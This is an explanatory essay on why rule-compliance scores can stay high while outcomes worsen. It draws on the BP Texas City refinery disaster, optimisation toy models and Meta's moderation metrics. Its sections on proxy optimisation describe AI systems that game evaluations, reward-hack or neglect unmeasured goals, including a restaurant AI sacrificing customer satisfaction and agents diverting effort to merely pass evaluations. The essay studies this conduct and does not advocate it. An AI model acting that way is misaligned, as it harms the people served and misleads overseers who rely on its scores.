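# When rule-compliance scores stay high while outcomes get worse

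## What does a compliance score measure?

A compliance score measures how often a system keeps or breaks its rules. Social platforms report the share of views that went to forbidden posts, companies testing self-driving cars have reported how often a test vehicle left self-driving mode, and AI developers report how often a model refuses a dangerous request. These scores can stay good while the people a system serves end up worse off, because the rules cover only part of what those people want from it. The problem is much older than these technologies, and one of the best-documented cases comes from an oil refinery.

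On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane components for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower while none flowed out, and a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid shot out of a vent stack and the vapour caught fire, most likely from an idling truck. Two official inquiries reported in 2007. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published *Refinery Explosion and Fire*. The other report came from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, which BP set up at the Board's urging under former Secretary of State James Baker.

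Both inquiries discussed at length the refinery's recordable injury rate, which had looked excellent. American employers calculate this rate as the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year, excluding deaths. In July 2004 the refinery's managers presented a "best ever" rate to a visiting BP chief executive, although a ruptured furnace pipe had caused a $30 million fire in March and a contractor had fallen to his death in May. Two more workers died that September. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's refining executives had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

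The injury rate may have understated injuries somewhat, since the site's own 2005 plan warned that staff were not reporting every incident for fear of the consequences. But an accurate rate would have misled BP just as badly. Injury rates mostly count slips, falls and other accidents that hurt one person at a time. Explosions are so rare that they barely affect the rate until one happens. Engineers call the work of preventing them process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic material inside the pipes, and the data on that looked poor. Reported leaks at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. The refinery had closed 95% of its process-safety action items in 2002 and only 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. A count of reported leaks can rise because people report more of them, but the fire and the deaths also suggest that process safety was poor. The Independent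 Safety Review Panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The Board listed poor measurement as one of several underlying causes, alongside years of budget cuts.

### The terms

A *constraint*, or rule, is a stated limit that each of a system's actions either meets or breaks. A *compliance score* is any figure that counts rules kept or broken, such as a pass rate, a violation count or a refusal rate. An *outcome measure* records what happened to the people or things the system exists to serve. A *proxy* is a quantity that someone measures or optimises in place of the one that matters. In medicine, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a "surrogate". *Misweighting* means giving a goal more or less weight than the people served would give it, without breaking a rule.

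By these definitions, the injury rate at Texas City was a narrow outcome measure, not a compliance score. BP used this count of hurt workers as a proxy for the safety of the whole plant. The refinery also had a programme to check for departures from safety policy, under which staff logged 48,000 observations of people at work in 2004. The programme seldom covered process safety, which the injury rate didn't measure either.

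In BP's bonus plan, cost categories made up 50% of the bonus and safety 10%. The only safety measure for 2003–2004 was the injury rate, so process safety had a weight of zero. The people who worked beside the distillation towers would probably have given it more weight.

### Three choices behind every score

A compliance score covers only the rules that someone chose to write. BP's "Golden Rules of Safety" dealt mainly with tasks such as working at heights, lifting loads and entering confined spaces, and did not specifically address process safety. A crew could have followed nearly all of them exactly while a pipe beside them corroded.

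Somebody also decides what counts as one case, which sets the score's denominator. When BP's refineries counted overdue pipe inspections, some counted whole piping systems, while others counted the individual points where an inspector measures the thickness of the pipe wall. A single system may have hundreds or thousands of these points. At the end of 2005, the Toledo refinery reported 1,803 overdue points and the Carson refinery reported 362 overdue systems, so nobody can tell from these numbers which was further behind. The Whiting refinery counted both ways, and reported 250 overdue systems and 51,870 overdue points for 2005. The Independent Safety Review Panel did not prefer either unit, but it noted that BP had made overdue inspections a company-wide safety metric in 2003 without choosing one.

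A compliance score also depends on who looks for breaches and how hard they look. BP's data for its Cherry Point refinery showed no overdue inspections in 2002, but that same year a BP audit team found 89 pressure safety valves, 37 tanks and 81 vessels there past their inspection dates. Staff may have cleared that backlog by the end of the year, but the panel's consultants later found overdue vessels and pipes there too, and the panel questioned whether BP's figures were valid. The federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had inspected the Texas City refinery several times before 2005 without identifying the likelihood of a catastrophe. After the explosion there, OSHA found 301 wilful violations.

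Some events are never counted because nobody collects reports of them. At the House Committee on Education and Labor's hearing *The BP Texas City Disaster and Worker Safety* (2007), chairman George Miller pointed out that his home county in California collected reports of near misses from its refineries but OSHA did not.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company runs an automated assistant that answers customers' questions. Each of the assistant's ten rules forbids something, such as disclosing another customer's data, offering a refund above a limit, or promising a delivery date. A program checks every conversation against all ten rules.

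| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Rule checks | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Failed checks | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Compliance score | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Customers whose problem was solved | 36,000 (72%) | 30,500 (61%) |
| Unsolved, with no rule broken | at least 12,000 | at least 17,500 |

The compliance score stayed the same, but 5,500 more customers left without an answer. The last row follows from the others. Each failed check belongs to one conversation, so at most 2,000 conversations per quarter contain a breach. Even if all of those conversations left the customer without an answer, 12,000 of the 14,000 unsolved cases in the first quarter and 17,500 of the 19,500 in the second involved no breach.

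Neither percentage can be calculated from the other, because one depends on whether each conversation is clean (contains no breach) and the other on whether it ends with the problem solved. If *p* is the share of clean conversations and *s* the share of solved ones, the share that is both clean and solved can lie anywhere between *p* + *s* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *p* and *s*. Even with *p* fixed at 96%, the lowest value these numbers allow, *s* can be anything from 0 to 100%. The two may well move together in practice, for instance if a rule requires the assistant to confirm that it has understood the question, but this would have to be measured.

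The example also shows that the score depends on the denominator. If the company had scored whole conversations instead of single checks, the same 2,000 failures could have produced a score of 96.0% instead of 99.6%.

Between the two quarters, the company may have adjusted the assistant to keep conversations short, and it began sending people a link to a help page and closing the case. That would be misweighting, because the assistant would be giving brevity more weight than customers want. Or the company may have launched a faulty product and the questions got harder, in which case the assistant may be as good as ever. Neither the fall from 72% to 61% nor the compliance score is enough to tell which happened.

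Adding an eleventh rule, "solve the customer's problem", would not help, because the checking program could not apply it. When a conversation ends, nobody yet knows whether the fix will hold. To find out, the company would have to ask the customer a week later, and it would then be collecting an outcome measure.

### Goodhart's law and four failures that look alike

A measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems optimise for it. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, written while he was at the Bank of England, he wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. A later and better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

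Texas City is a small example in reverse, where effort dropped once it no longer earned a bonus. BP stopped counting closed process-safety action items in its bonus formula in 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager indicated that the closure rate had fallen since then. Goodhart's law, however, assumes that the measure first tracked the goal and that somebody then put pressure on it. The invented assistant's case requires neither assumption, because its ten rules never had anything to do with solving problems.

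Several different things can go wrong behind a good score, and from the outside they are hard to tell apart.

*Undetected rule-breaking* is the simplest case. The rules are sound, but the system breaks them and nobody notices. Many of the 301 violations at Texas City were presumably of this kind. Better inspection finds the violations, and the score then falls to its true level.

*Gaming the test* means satisfying a check without doing what the check is for. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that staff had ticked off the safety analysis for the contractors' trailers without doing any significant analysis of the hazard. All 15 victims died in and around those trailers. Staff had also ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure that nobody had completed, which is closer to plain rule-breaking.

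A badly written rule can do harm even when everyone obeys it. In September 2004, three workers at Texas City opened a pipe they believed was isolated, and hot water and steam burned them, two fatally. The head of the site later said the crew had locked out the pump by the established procedure and had violated no work rule. The pipework gave them no way to check for trapped pressure. Investigators recommended changing the procedure and the engineering specifications, which is the right remedy when a rule covers a danger inadequately.

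*Misweighting* can remain even when the inspectors are thorough, the records are honest and the rules are well drafted. Rules leave most decisions open, such as how much to spend on old pipes this year or how long an assistant should persist with a difficult customer. Consultants who surveyed Texas City shortly before the explosion reported that managers watched individual safety closely because it "counted" for or against them during their time in post. Saving money on equipment was more acceptable because the consequences might come after they had left.

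This can happen without anyone lying. The two inquiries differ somewhat on BP's motives. The Board held that cost-cutting by BP and the previous owner, Amoco, had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. The Independent Safety Review Panel, whose terms of reference excluded apportioning blame, said it lacked the information to determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. It described a "false sense of confidence" instead. On either account, the executives who praised the refinery's progress in early 2005 seem to have believed the figures they saw.

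All four failures were present at once at Texas City. That is probably normal, and it matters for the remedy. Stricter inspection would have exposed the broken rules and the empty box-ticking, but it would not have changed a bonus plan that gave no weight to process safety.

### Why organisations count compliance anyway

Compliance scores have several advantages. They give early information, since an inspector can see today that a valve is overdue for testing, whereas the explosion it might cause may be ten years away or may never happen. Major accidents are also so infrequent, and so different from one another, that past ones are a poor guide to the next. Compliance scores are cheap to produce because the organisation often has the records already. The panel was not surprised that BP relied on injury rates, given that OSHA required companies to track injuries and nothing else of the kind,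 and it did not think BP was unusual. Breaches are also easier to attribute, because a missed inspection has a date, a place and a person responsible, while the causes of the Texas City explosion built up over a decade of budgets and under two owners. And a regulator can enforce a rule before anyone gets hurt, which it can hardly do with an outcome.

Narrow figures can be accurate too. In *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, the head of the refiners' association argued that refineries protect workers better than almost any other branch of manufacturing. Bill Hoyle, a retired manager of investigations at the Chemical Safety Board, disagreed that low injury rates indicate a safe workplace, noting that Texas City had a very low injury rate and a process safety programme "in shambles". Both could be right, since an industry that is good at preventing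 falls may still be bad at preventing fires.

The official response to the Texas City explosion was to track more indicators and choose them better. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, the Board's March 2025 digest, describes the industry standard that followed in 2010. It has four tiers of process-safety indicators, two suitable for public reporting and two for use inside a plant. Several indicators the inquiries favoured, such as inspections done on time and action items closed, are themselves compliance scores. They relate much more closely to the danger than a count of minor injuries does. Even so, the panel warned that a plant that has inspected the vast majority of its equipment on schedule may still suffer a catastrophic accident.

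## Why can a system keep every rule and still serve its purpose worse?

A rule removes some of a system's options, and the system chooses among the rest according to its objective. Mathematicians call this constrained optimisation, which means making a quantity, the objective, as large as possible within a set of limits. When an objective combines several goals, each goal has a weight, and the weights determine how much of one goal the system gives up to get more of another. A compliance score records only whether the chosen option is within the limits, so every option within them would get the same score.

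Few real systems maximise a formula exactly. An algorithm trained to raise viewing time comes close, and a refinery manager with a bonus plan does so loosely. The mathematics is useful for both because it isolates the harm that wrong weights can cause when nobody breaks a rule.

### Eight units of effort

Suppose a platform divides eight units of effort between engagement, *e*, and its users' well-being, *w*. Users value the two equally and each brings diminishing returns, so the true value of a split is √*e* + √*w*. The platform has promised advertisers an audience, so its one rule is to put at least two units into engagement.

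| What the system maximises | *e* | *w* | True value | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*e* + √*w* (equal weights) | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 100% |
| √*e* + 0.25√*w* | 7.53 | 0.47 | 3.43 | 100% |
| √*e* (well-being ignored) | 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 100% |

A system that gives well-being a weight of 0.25 shifts effort between engagement and well-being until a little more effort on either would add the same amount to its objective. An extra unit adds 1/(2√*e*) if spent on engagement and 0.25/(2√*w*) if spent on well-being, and these are equal when *w* is one-sixteenth of *e*. With the correct weight, which is four times larger, *w* and *e* would be equal. Users lose about 14% of the attainable value, or 29% if the system ignores well-being altogether.

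The *shadow price* of a limit is the amount by which the objective would rise, per unit, if the limit loosened slightly. A little more total effort would raise the equal-weight system's objective by 0.25 per unit, so the eight-unit budget has a positive shadow price. The advertisers' rule has a shadow price of zero for all three systems because each already spends at least four units on engagement. The platform could delete the rule without changing anything. Economists say that such a limit does not *bind*. Complying with it gives no evidence about how a system trades engagement against well-being.

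Now the platform adds a rule that well-being must get at least one unit. The system that ignores well-being moves to exactly one, which raises the true value from 2.83 to √7 + 1, or about 3.65. The system with a weight of 0.25 also moves to exactly one, so the rule binds for both and they now behave identically. The system that ignores well-being would gain about 0.19 per unit if the rule were loosened slightly, while its users would gain about 0.31 per unit if it were tightened slightly. The equal-weight system already gave well-being four units, so it doesn't change.

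New rules help here, but a system with the wrong weights only just satisfies them, so the result depends on how strict they are. For the system that ignores well-being, the true value varies with the required minimum as follows.

| Minimum for well-being | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.83 | 3.65 | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.97 | 3.86 |

A minimum of four works best, but a platform that knew this could probably have set the right weights from the start. A rough minimum still helps, since any minimum from one to six recovers at least about 70% of the loss. With a minimum of seven, the platform could no longer keep both rules.

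Recording the amounts would also preserve information that a pass mark discards. A platform's records would then show one system at four and two at exactly one, the minimum. A system that stays at the minimum month after month is probably under pressure to go lower, although the same pattern would appear if the minimum happened to be set at the right level.

### What happens to a goal that nobody wrote down

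*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) works out when leaving a goal out of the objective must lead to a bad outcome. In its model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and a person wants more of each. Raising any attribute uses up shared resources, and a state is feasible only if it stays within the resources available. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The person cannot write down all *L* attributes, so they give a machine a proxy that depends on only *J* of them. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

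Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best feasible state has five of each, for a total of 20. Revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If the proxy is the sum of those two, its maximum has about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total utility of about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated optimizing a proxy from a state rich in diversity and well-being, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting level for every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

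Their first theorem is that if such a process brings the world to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

The eight-unit example shows why the harm can come late. The system starts with two units on each goal and four idle, which gives a true value of 2.83. If it ignores well-being, it may use up the idle units first, which raises engagement to six units and the true value to 3.86. After that, it can only increase engagement by taking units from well-being, and the true value falls back to 2.83 by the time well-being reaches zero. Goodhart's law describes this pattern. Engagement rises throughout, and anyone who compared it with outcomes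 during the first stage would have seen both rise.

An attribute can reach its floor without disaster if the floor is tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation must eventually push utility down to any chosen level. One condition, called compactness, is roughly that going far enough in any direction either requires more resources than are available or makes the world worse than that level. This is more likely to hold when further gains in an attribute add less utility and use more resources, because trades that were worthwhile at first then become bad ones. The theorem also requires that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. When both conditions hold, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility down to the chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the machine searches. The eight-unit example doesn't meet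 the requirement about floors, because well-being cannot go below zero and the true value never falls below 2.83.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), finds compactness both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a floor can prevent an overall loss. In Neth's example, happiness *x* and beauty *y* are jointly limited by 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, neither can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only happiness. Optimizing the proxy leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is a small gain for someone who started with two of each but a loss for someone who started with three of each. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value, and proxies can surely fail even where there is a limit to how bad things can get.

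Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that the best feasible state has some omitted attribute above its floor. If it does, optimising the proxy misses that state. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current one. If both are true, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

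These conditions correspond to two meanings of "worse" that are easy to confuse. A system that ignores well-being always does worse than the best split of eight units, but it does worse than its own starting point only if that point was worth more than 2.83. A service can also improve for years while its weights stay wrong. Doubling the effort to 16 units brings even the system with a weight of 0.25 to a true value of 4.85. That is more than the 4.00 the equal-weight system got from eight units, but less than the 5.66 that the best split of 16 units would give.

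One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Gains in a suitably chosen proxy are then gains in utility, because nothing else has changed. However, the machine would have to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down, and they expect this to remain hard to do robustly.

The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world, then issues a new proxy or switches the machine off. Without further assumptions, this doesn't help, because the machine might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the safest policy is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which takes from the omitted attributes only what it needs for the proxy. The person builds each proxy from the attributes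 with the highest *sensitivity*, the extra utility per additional unit of resources given to them at that moment. In the eight-unit example, with seven units on engagement and one on well-being, the sensitivities are 0.19 and 0.5, so the next proxy should be well-being. Each revision then brings an improvement, provided the machine changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts.

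The remedies can also be combined: if each proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and the machine freezes all the others, the process leads to the best feasible state. Neth objects that this assumes the original problem is already solved, because a person who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. Neth also considers a more modest policy of stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. Even that requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, and the effects of optimisation may arrive late or be hard to separate from other causes.

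### A goal with the wrong weight

Adding the missing goal to the objective does not fully solve the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. They prove that any point on the Pareto frontier (the set of feasible states where one attribute can rise only if another falls) maximizes some objective of this kind, including the point people like least. In their example, a restaurant's AI system has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. The system may still buy ever cheaper ingredients until it has sacrificed satisfaction completely.

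The eight-unit example shows that a simple objective can cause this. Suppose the system maximises *e* + 0.25*w*, with no diminishing returns. Both goals count, but each unit of effort adds four times as much to the objective when it goes to engagement, so the system puts all eight units there. Users get 2.83, the same as they get from a system that ignores well-being. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such objectives exist. How often training produces them is an open question.

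A small error in the objective can lead a system away from its purpose in other settings too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a toy world in which a system should pass through an intermediate goal on the way to a final one. If the objective gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, the system may get the highest average reward by staying there forever. Reaching the final goal brings a far larger reward, but a very long wait follows. The result depends on that wait being long and the final reward being large.

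*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) suggests how an AI system could come to have the wrong weights. It describes a trained system's behaviour as a mixture, in which a share λ follows the evaluation signal from training and the rest follows what the designers want. A quality that the evaluation misses keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight. If training rewards engagement correctly but doesn't reward well-being, a λ of 0.75 gives well-being the weight of 0.25 in the table above.

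Wang and Huang prove that any such system does worse than the ideal and never puts more than the ideal effort into the qualities that its evaluation misses. When every quality gets some effort, as in the eight-unit example, those qualities get strictly less than the ideal. This result is inevitable, as Wang and Huang say, given the mixture, a λ above zero and an evaluation that leaves out some of the qualities that matter. But the comparison is with an ideal system, so the theorem does not imply that users end up worse off than before.

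### Paying for the part that can be measured

Wang and Huang adapted their argument from the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should reward a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their main examples was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests do not cover. (Strong rewards can also tempt people to break rules outright, like the South Carolina teacher caught passing test answers to pupils in 1989.)

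Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus per unit of measured basic skills:

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic and higher-order skills, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how steeply the teacher's cost of effort rises for each, and C₁₂ describes how much effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and the random error in the test is σ².

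If the test has no error, the denominator is 1 and the best bonus equals the numerator. With both benefits set to 1, the best bonus is 1 when the two kinds of teaching do not affect each other's cost. If they compete, with C₁₂/C₂₂ at 0.5, it falls to 0.5. At a ratio of 1 it is zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, with a ratio of −0.5, it rises to 1.5. An employer therefore cannot judge how strongly to reward the measured task without knowing how it interacts with the unmeasured one.

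Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if a job is worth nothing to the customer unless an unmeasured task is also done, the best contract of the type they study is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They use this to explain why home-renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder racing for a bonus would skimp on courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. They acknowledge that customers' repeated design changes may also be a reason. The fixed-wage result assumes that workers can move their attention freely between tasks and would do a fair amount of work without a bonus.

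BP's bonus plan was close to the opposite of this advice, with half its weight on costs and none on process safety. The advice has to be adapted for software, because a ranking algorithm has no professional pride to motivate it once its designers remove the reward. The nearest equivalent is probably to optimise the measured goal less hard. Cross and colleagues point to *quantilisers*, which choose from a top share of the available actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

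Some evidence from real firms fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. Other theories could also explain these contract choices, and the evidence doesn't show how much unmeasured work suffers under a bonus.

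When an employer can separate the tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the measurable ones to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else. This doesn't work when a single act involves both kinds of task, as with speed and care in factory work. Recommendation systems have the same problem because each post they select can affect both engagement and well-being.

### Where the argument does not apply

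None of these models shows that high compliance and poor outcomes usually go together. The argument holds only when goals compete for the same resources, and many do not. A system with spare resources can do better on one goal without doing worse on another. Some goals also improve together. In Wang and Huang's example, extra reasoning makes an AI model's answer both more accurate and more coherent, so coherence improves even if the evaluation covers only accuracy. Such overlap reduces the neglect of unmeasured qualities but does not eliminate it unless the overlap is complete.

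If the same work both keeps the rules and serves people, pushing harder on the rules is the right policy, and under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula the bonus should be larger. But it is hard to know whether this is the case. Scores and outcomes may rise together because the work overlaps, because the organisation is spending more on everything, or because it still has idle resources to use. Past figures may look the same in all three cases, though only in the last should we expect scores and outcomes to diverge soon.

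The theorems also assume that optimisation continues to the end. Neth points out that they give no timetable. A system whose operators optimise gently or revise its goals often may never reach the harmful stage. A wrong weight also doesn't always change behaviour. In the market that *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models, an AI agent that gives a small weight to merely passing evaluations may still do useful work because useful work earns more. But if enough other agents divert effort from useful work to make shared losses likely, useful work earns less, and the same small weight can lead the agent to divert effort too.

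Finally, omitting a goal makes outcomes worse only if the goal matters enough. Neth describes a case in which two goods share a budget, so each extra unit of one means one less unit of the other, and the second is worth twice as much per unit. A proxy that counts only the second good leads to the best feasible state, even though it reduces the first to its minimum. So after finding a goal that no rule or metric covers, someone still has to show that people value it and that the system is taking resources away from it.

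### Can more rules catch up?

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports both rules and weak incentives. An employer who cannot measure how well people work can at least forbid distractions, and banning personal phone calls is easier to enforce than limiting them to 2% of working hours. On this view, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy are a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, but they also forbid activities that would be worthwhile in moderation.

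*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues for using a great many requirements, because people find it much easier to list specific requirements than to express everything they want in a single objective. Each requirement has its own test situations and threshold, and a system gets no extra credit for exceeding the threshold. The paper's example is a driving model trained to imitate human drivers. The model could improve its average score by predicting more exactly where people steer on wide roads, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. A separate threshold for hazards prevents better predictions on wide roads from making up for a collision.

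Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose checking the list itself by testing the system on requirements that were left out of training. If it does well, it has probably learned more than the list. Their first theorem gives a sufficient number of tests. Suppose a developer measures the system's average squared shortfall on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants to know to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, how much worse the system does on unseen requirements. By the theorem, 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 test cases would be enough. The paper's second method is designed to need fewer cases.

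The guarantee covers only the population from which the developer draws the requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose a population that captures what people want. The invented customer-service assistant's ten rules were all prohibitions. Testing it on a thousand more prohibitions would not have revealed that it failed to solve some customers' problems.

A new rule can also draw effort away from goals that no rule covers yet. Suppose the platform in the example has 12 units to divide among three equally valued goals, engagement, well-being and diversity of content, and the system gives the last two a weight of 0.25 each. It puts 10.67 units into engagement and 0.67 into each of the others, for a true value of 4.90 out of a possible 6. A rule requiring four units for well-being raises the true value to 5.43 but reduces diversity's share from 0.67 units to 0.47. A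 second rule requiring four units for diversity brings the true value to 6. Rule-writers can therefore eliminate the shortfall when the list of goals is short and stable.

Wang and Huang argue that for AI agents the list of qualities to check is long and unstable. An agent with 10 software tools has 45 pairs of tools that might interact badly, one with 20 has 190, and one with 40 has 780. Each new tool is easy to add but takes more work to check than the last, because it must be checked against all the existing ones. If a fixed share of the pairs needs separate checks, and the resources for checking grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that the checks cover falls towards zero. They argue that a single overall score for the agent's work does not solve this, because it combines every quality into one number.

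The arithmetic is sound, but the inference that harm grows as coverage shrinks is weaker. Wang and Huang's main theorem proves that some loss exists whenever coverage is incomplete, but not that the loss grows as coverage shrinks. Their ratio also counts every quality equally, though most of the unchecked pairs may hardly matter. And a single rule can cover many pairs. For example, a ban on disclosing customers' data applies to every combination of tools. It is harder to check whether the tools together solved the customer's problem.

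## What do low violation rates on social platforms leave out?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes two compliance scores for its moderation of users' posts. *Prevalence* is the estimated share of content views that went to rule-breaking content. Meta estimates it by having reviewers label the content in a sample of views as allowed or forbidden. If 10 of 10,000 sampled views showed forbidden nudity, the prevalence of nudity would be 0.1%. *Enforcement precision* is the share of Meta's content removals that were correct under its own rules.

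Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation.

| | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |
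| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Events in the world |

The two scores work well together because precision reflects the posts Meta removed by mistake and prevalence reflects the forbidden posts people saw anyway. Precision alone would be a poor guide. Suppose users publish 1,000 forbidden posts. A cautious platform removes 100 posts, 91 of them correctly, and a thorough one removes 1,000, 910 of them correctly. Both have a precision of 91%, but the cautious platform leaves up 909 forbidden posts and the thorough one only 90. Prevalence is also more useful than a count of removals, which rises both when moderators catch more and when users break the rules more often.

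As with BP's overdue inspections, the rate depends heavily on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the same mistakes as about one in ten removals and as fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content. Both figures are correct, but people post hundreds of billions of pieces a quarter, and an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100 million mistaken removals for every 100 billion pieces.

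### Reviewer training can move the figure

In the third quarter of 2025, the prevalence of nudity and violent content rose on both platforms, as did bullying and harassment on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better training and new workflows for its reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. In the next quarter, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says it "appeared to increase", again because of reviewer training and workflows.

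If that explanation is right, what people saw on Instagram may not have changed, even though the figure rose by about half. The later rise in violent content there was proportionally about as large, and Meta attributes it to real events, but readers couldn't distinguish the two rises using the percentages alone.

Meta deserves some credit for disclosing this. Better training presumably brings the estimate closer to the truth, which would mean the earlier figure was too low. If the real amount of nudity stayed constant and the new labels are correct, the old estimate missed roughly a third of it.

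Meta has since changed its method again. In March 2026 it announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The fall in nudity on Facebook in the table above may therefore reflect both better enforcement and the new method. Meta credits enforcement and could well be right. Labelling one sample with both the old and new methods would show how much the change in method contributed. Using similar models to remove posts and to label the sample is also risky, because any kind of nudity that both models miss would stay on the platform and not be counted in the estimate.

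Quarterly averages also obscure short failures. In late 2025, a software bug at Meta more than doubled the number of mistaken removals for what the company calls a very brief period. The error rate otherwise held steady.

Both scores also depend on the rules. If Meta narrowed a rule, posts it no longer covered would stop counting as violations, and prevalence would fall even if people saw the same posts.

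### What Instagram's users reported

In the summer of 2021, Instagram surveyed its users using the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), which is described in a slide deck that became public as a court exhibit in January 2024 (Instagram, 2024). Its existing survey, TRIPS, concentrated on experiences that broke a policy, and the researchers wanted to include other things that upset people. They listed 22 issues, some serious, such as unwanted sexual advances, bullying and threats of self-harm, and others annoyances, such as too many advertisements or an app that keeps freezing.

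The survey went to a random sample of users. Each person answered questions about five of the 22 issues, chosen at random, and said whether they had experienced each one in the last seven days, longer ago or never. Overall, 51.6% reported experiencing at least one of their five issues in the past week. The share was 54.1% among 13- to 15-year-olds, 57.3% among 16- and 17-year-olds, and 31.2% among people aged 45 and over.

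The 51.6% figure understates how many people would have reported at least one issue if the survey had asked about all 22. But it is far too broad to measure harm, because someone whose app crashed counts the same as someone who received a threat. The rates for single issues are more useful. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. Boys of that age were more likely than girls to say that someone had bullied them (14.4% against 8.6%).

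The survey became widely known through Arturo Bejar, an engineer who led Facebook's user-protection group until 2015 and consulted for Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a Senate subcommittee about an email he sent to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other leaders in October 2021. According to early results in the email, 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 21.8% had been bullied and 39.4% had compared themselves unfavourably with others. The research team later revised the figure for sexual advances to 13%.

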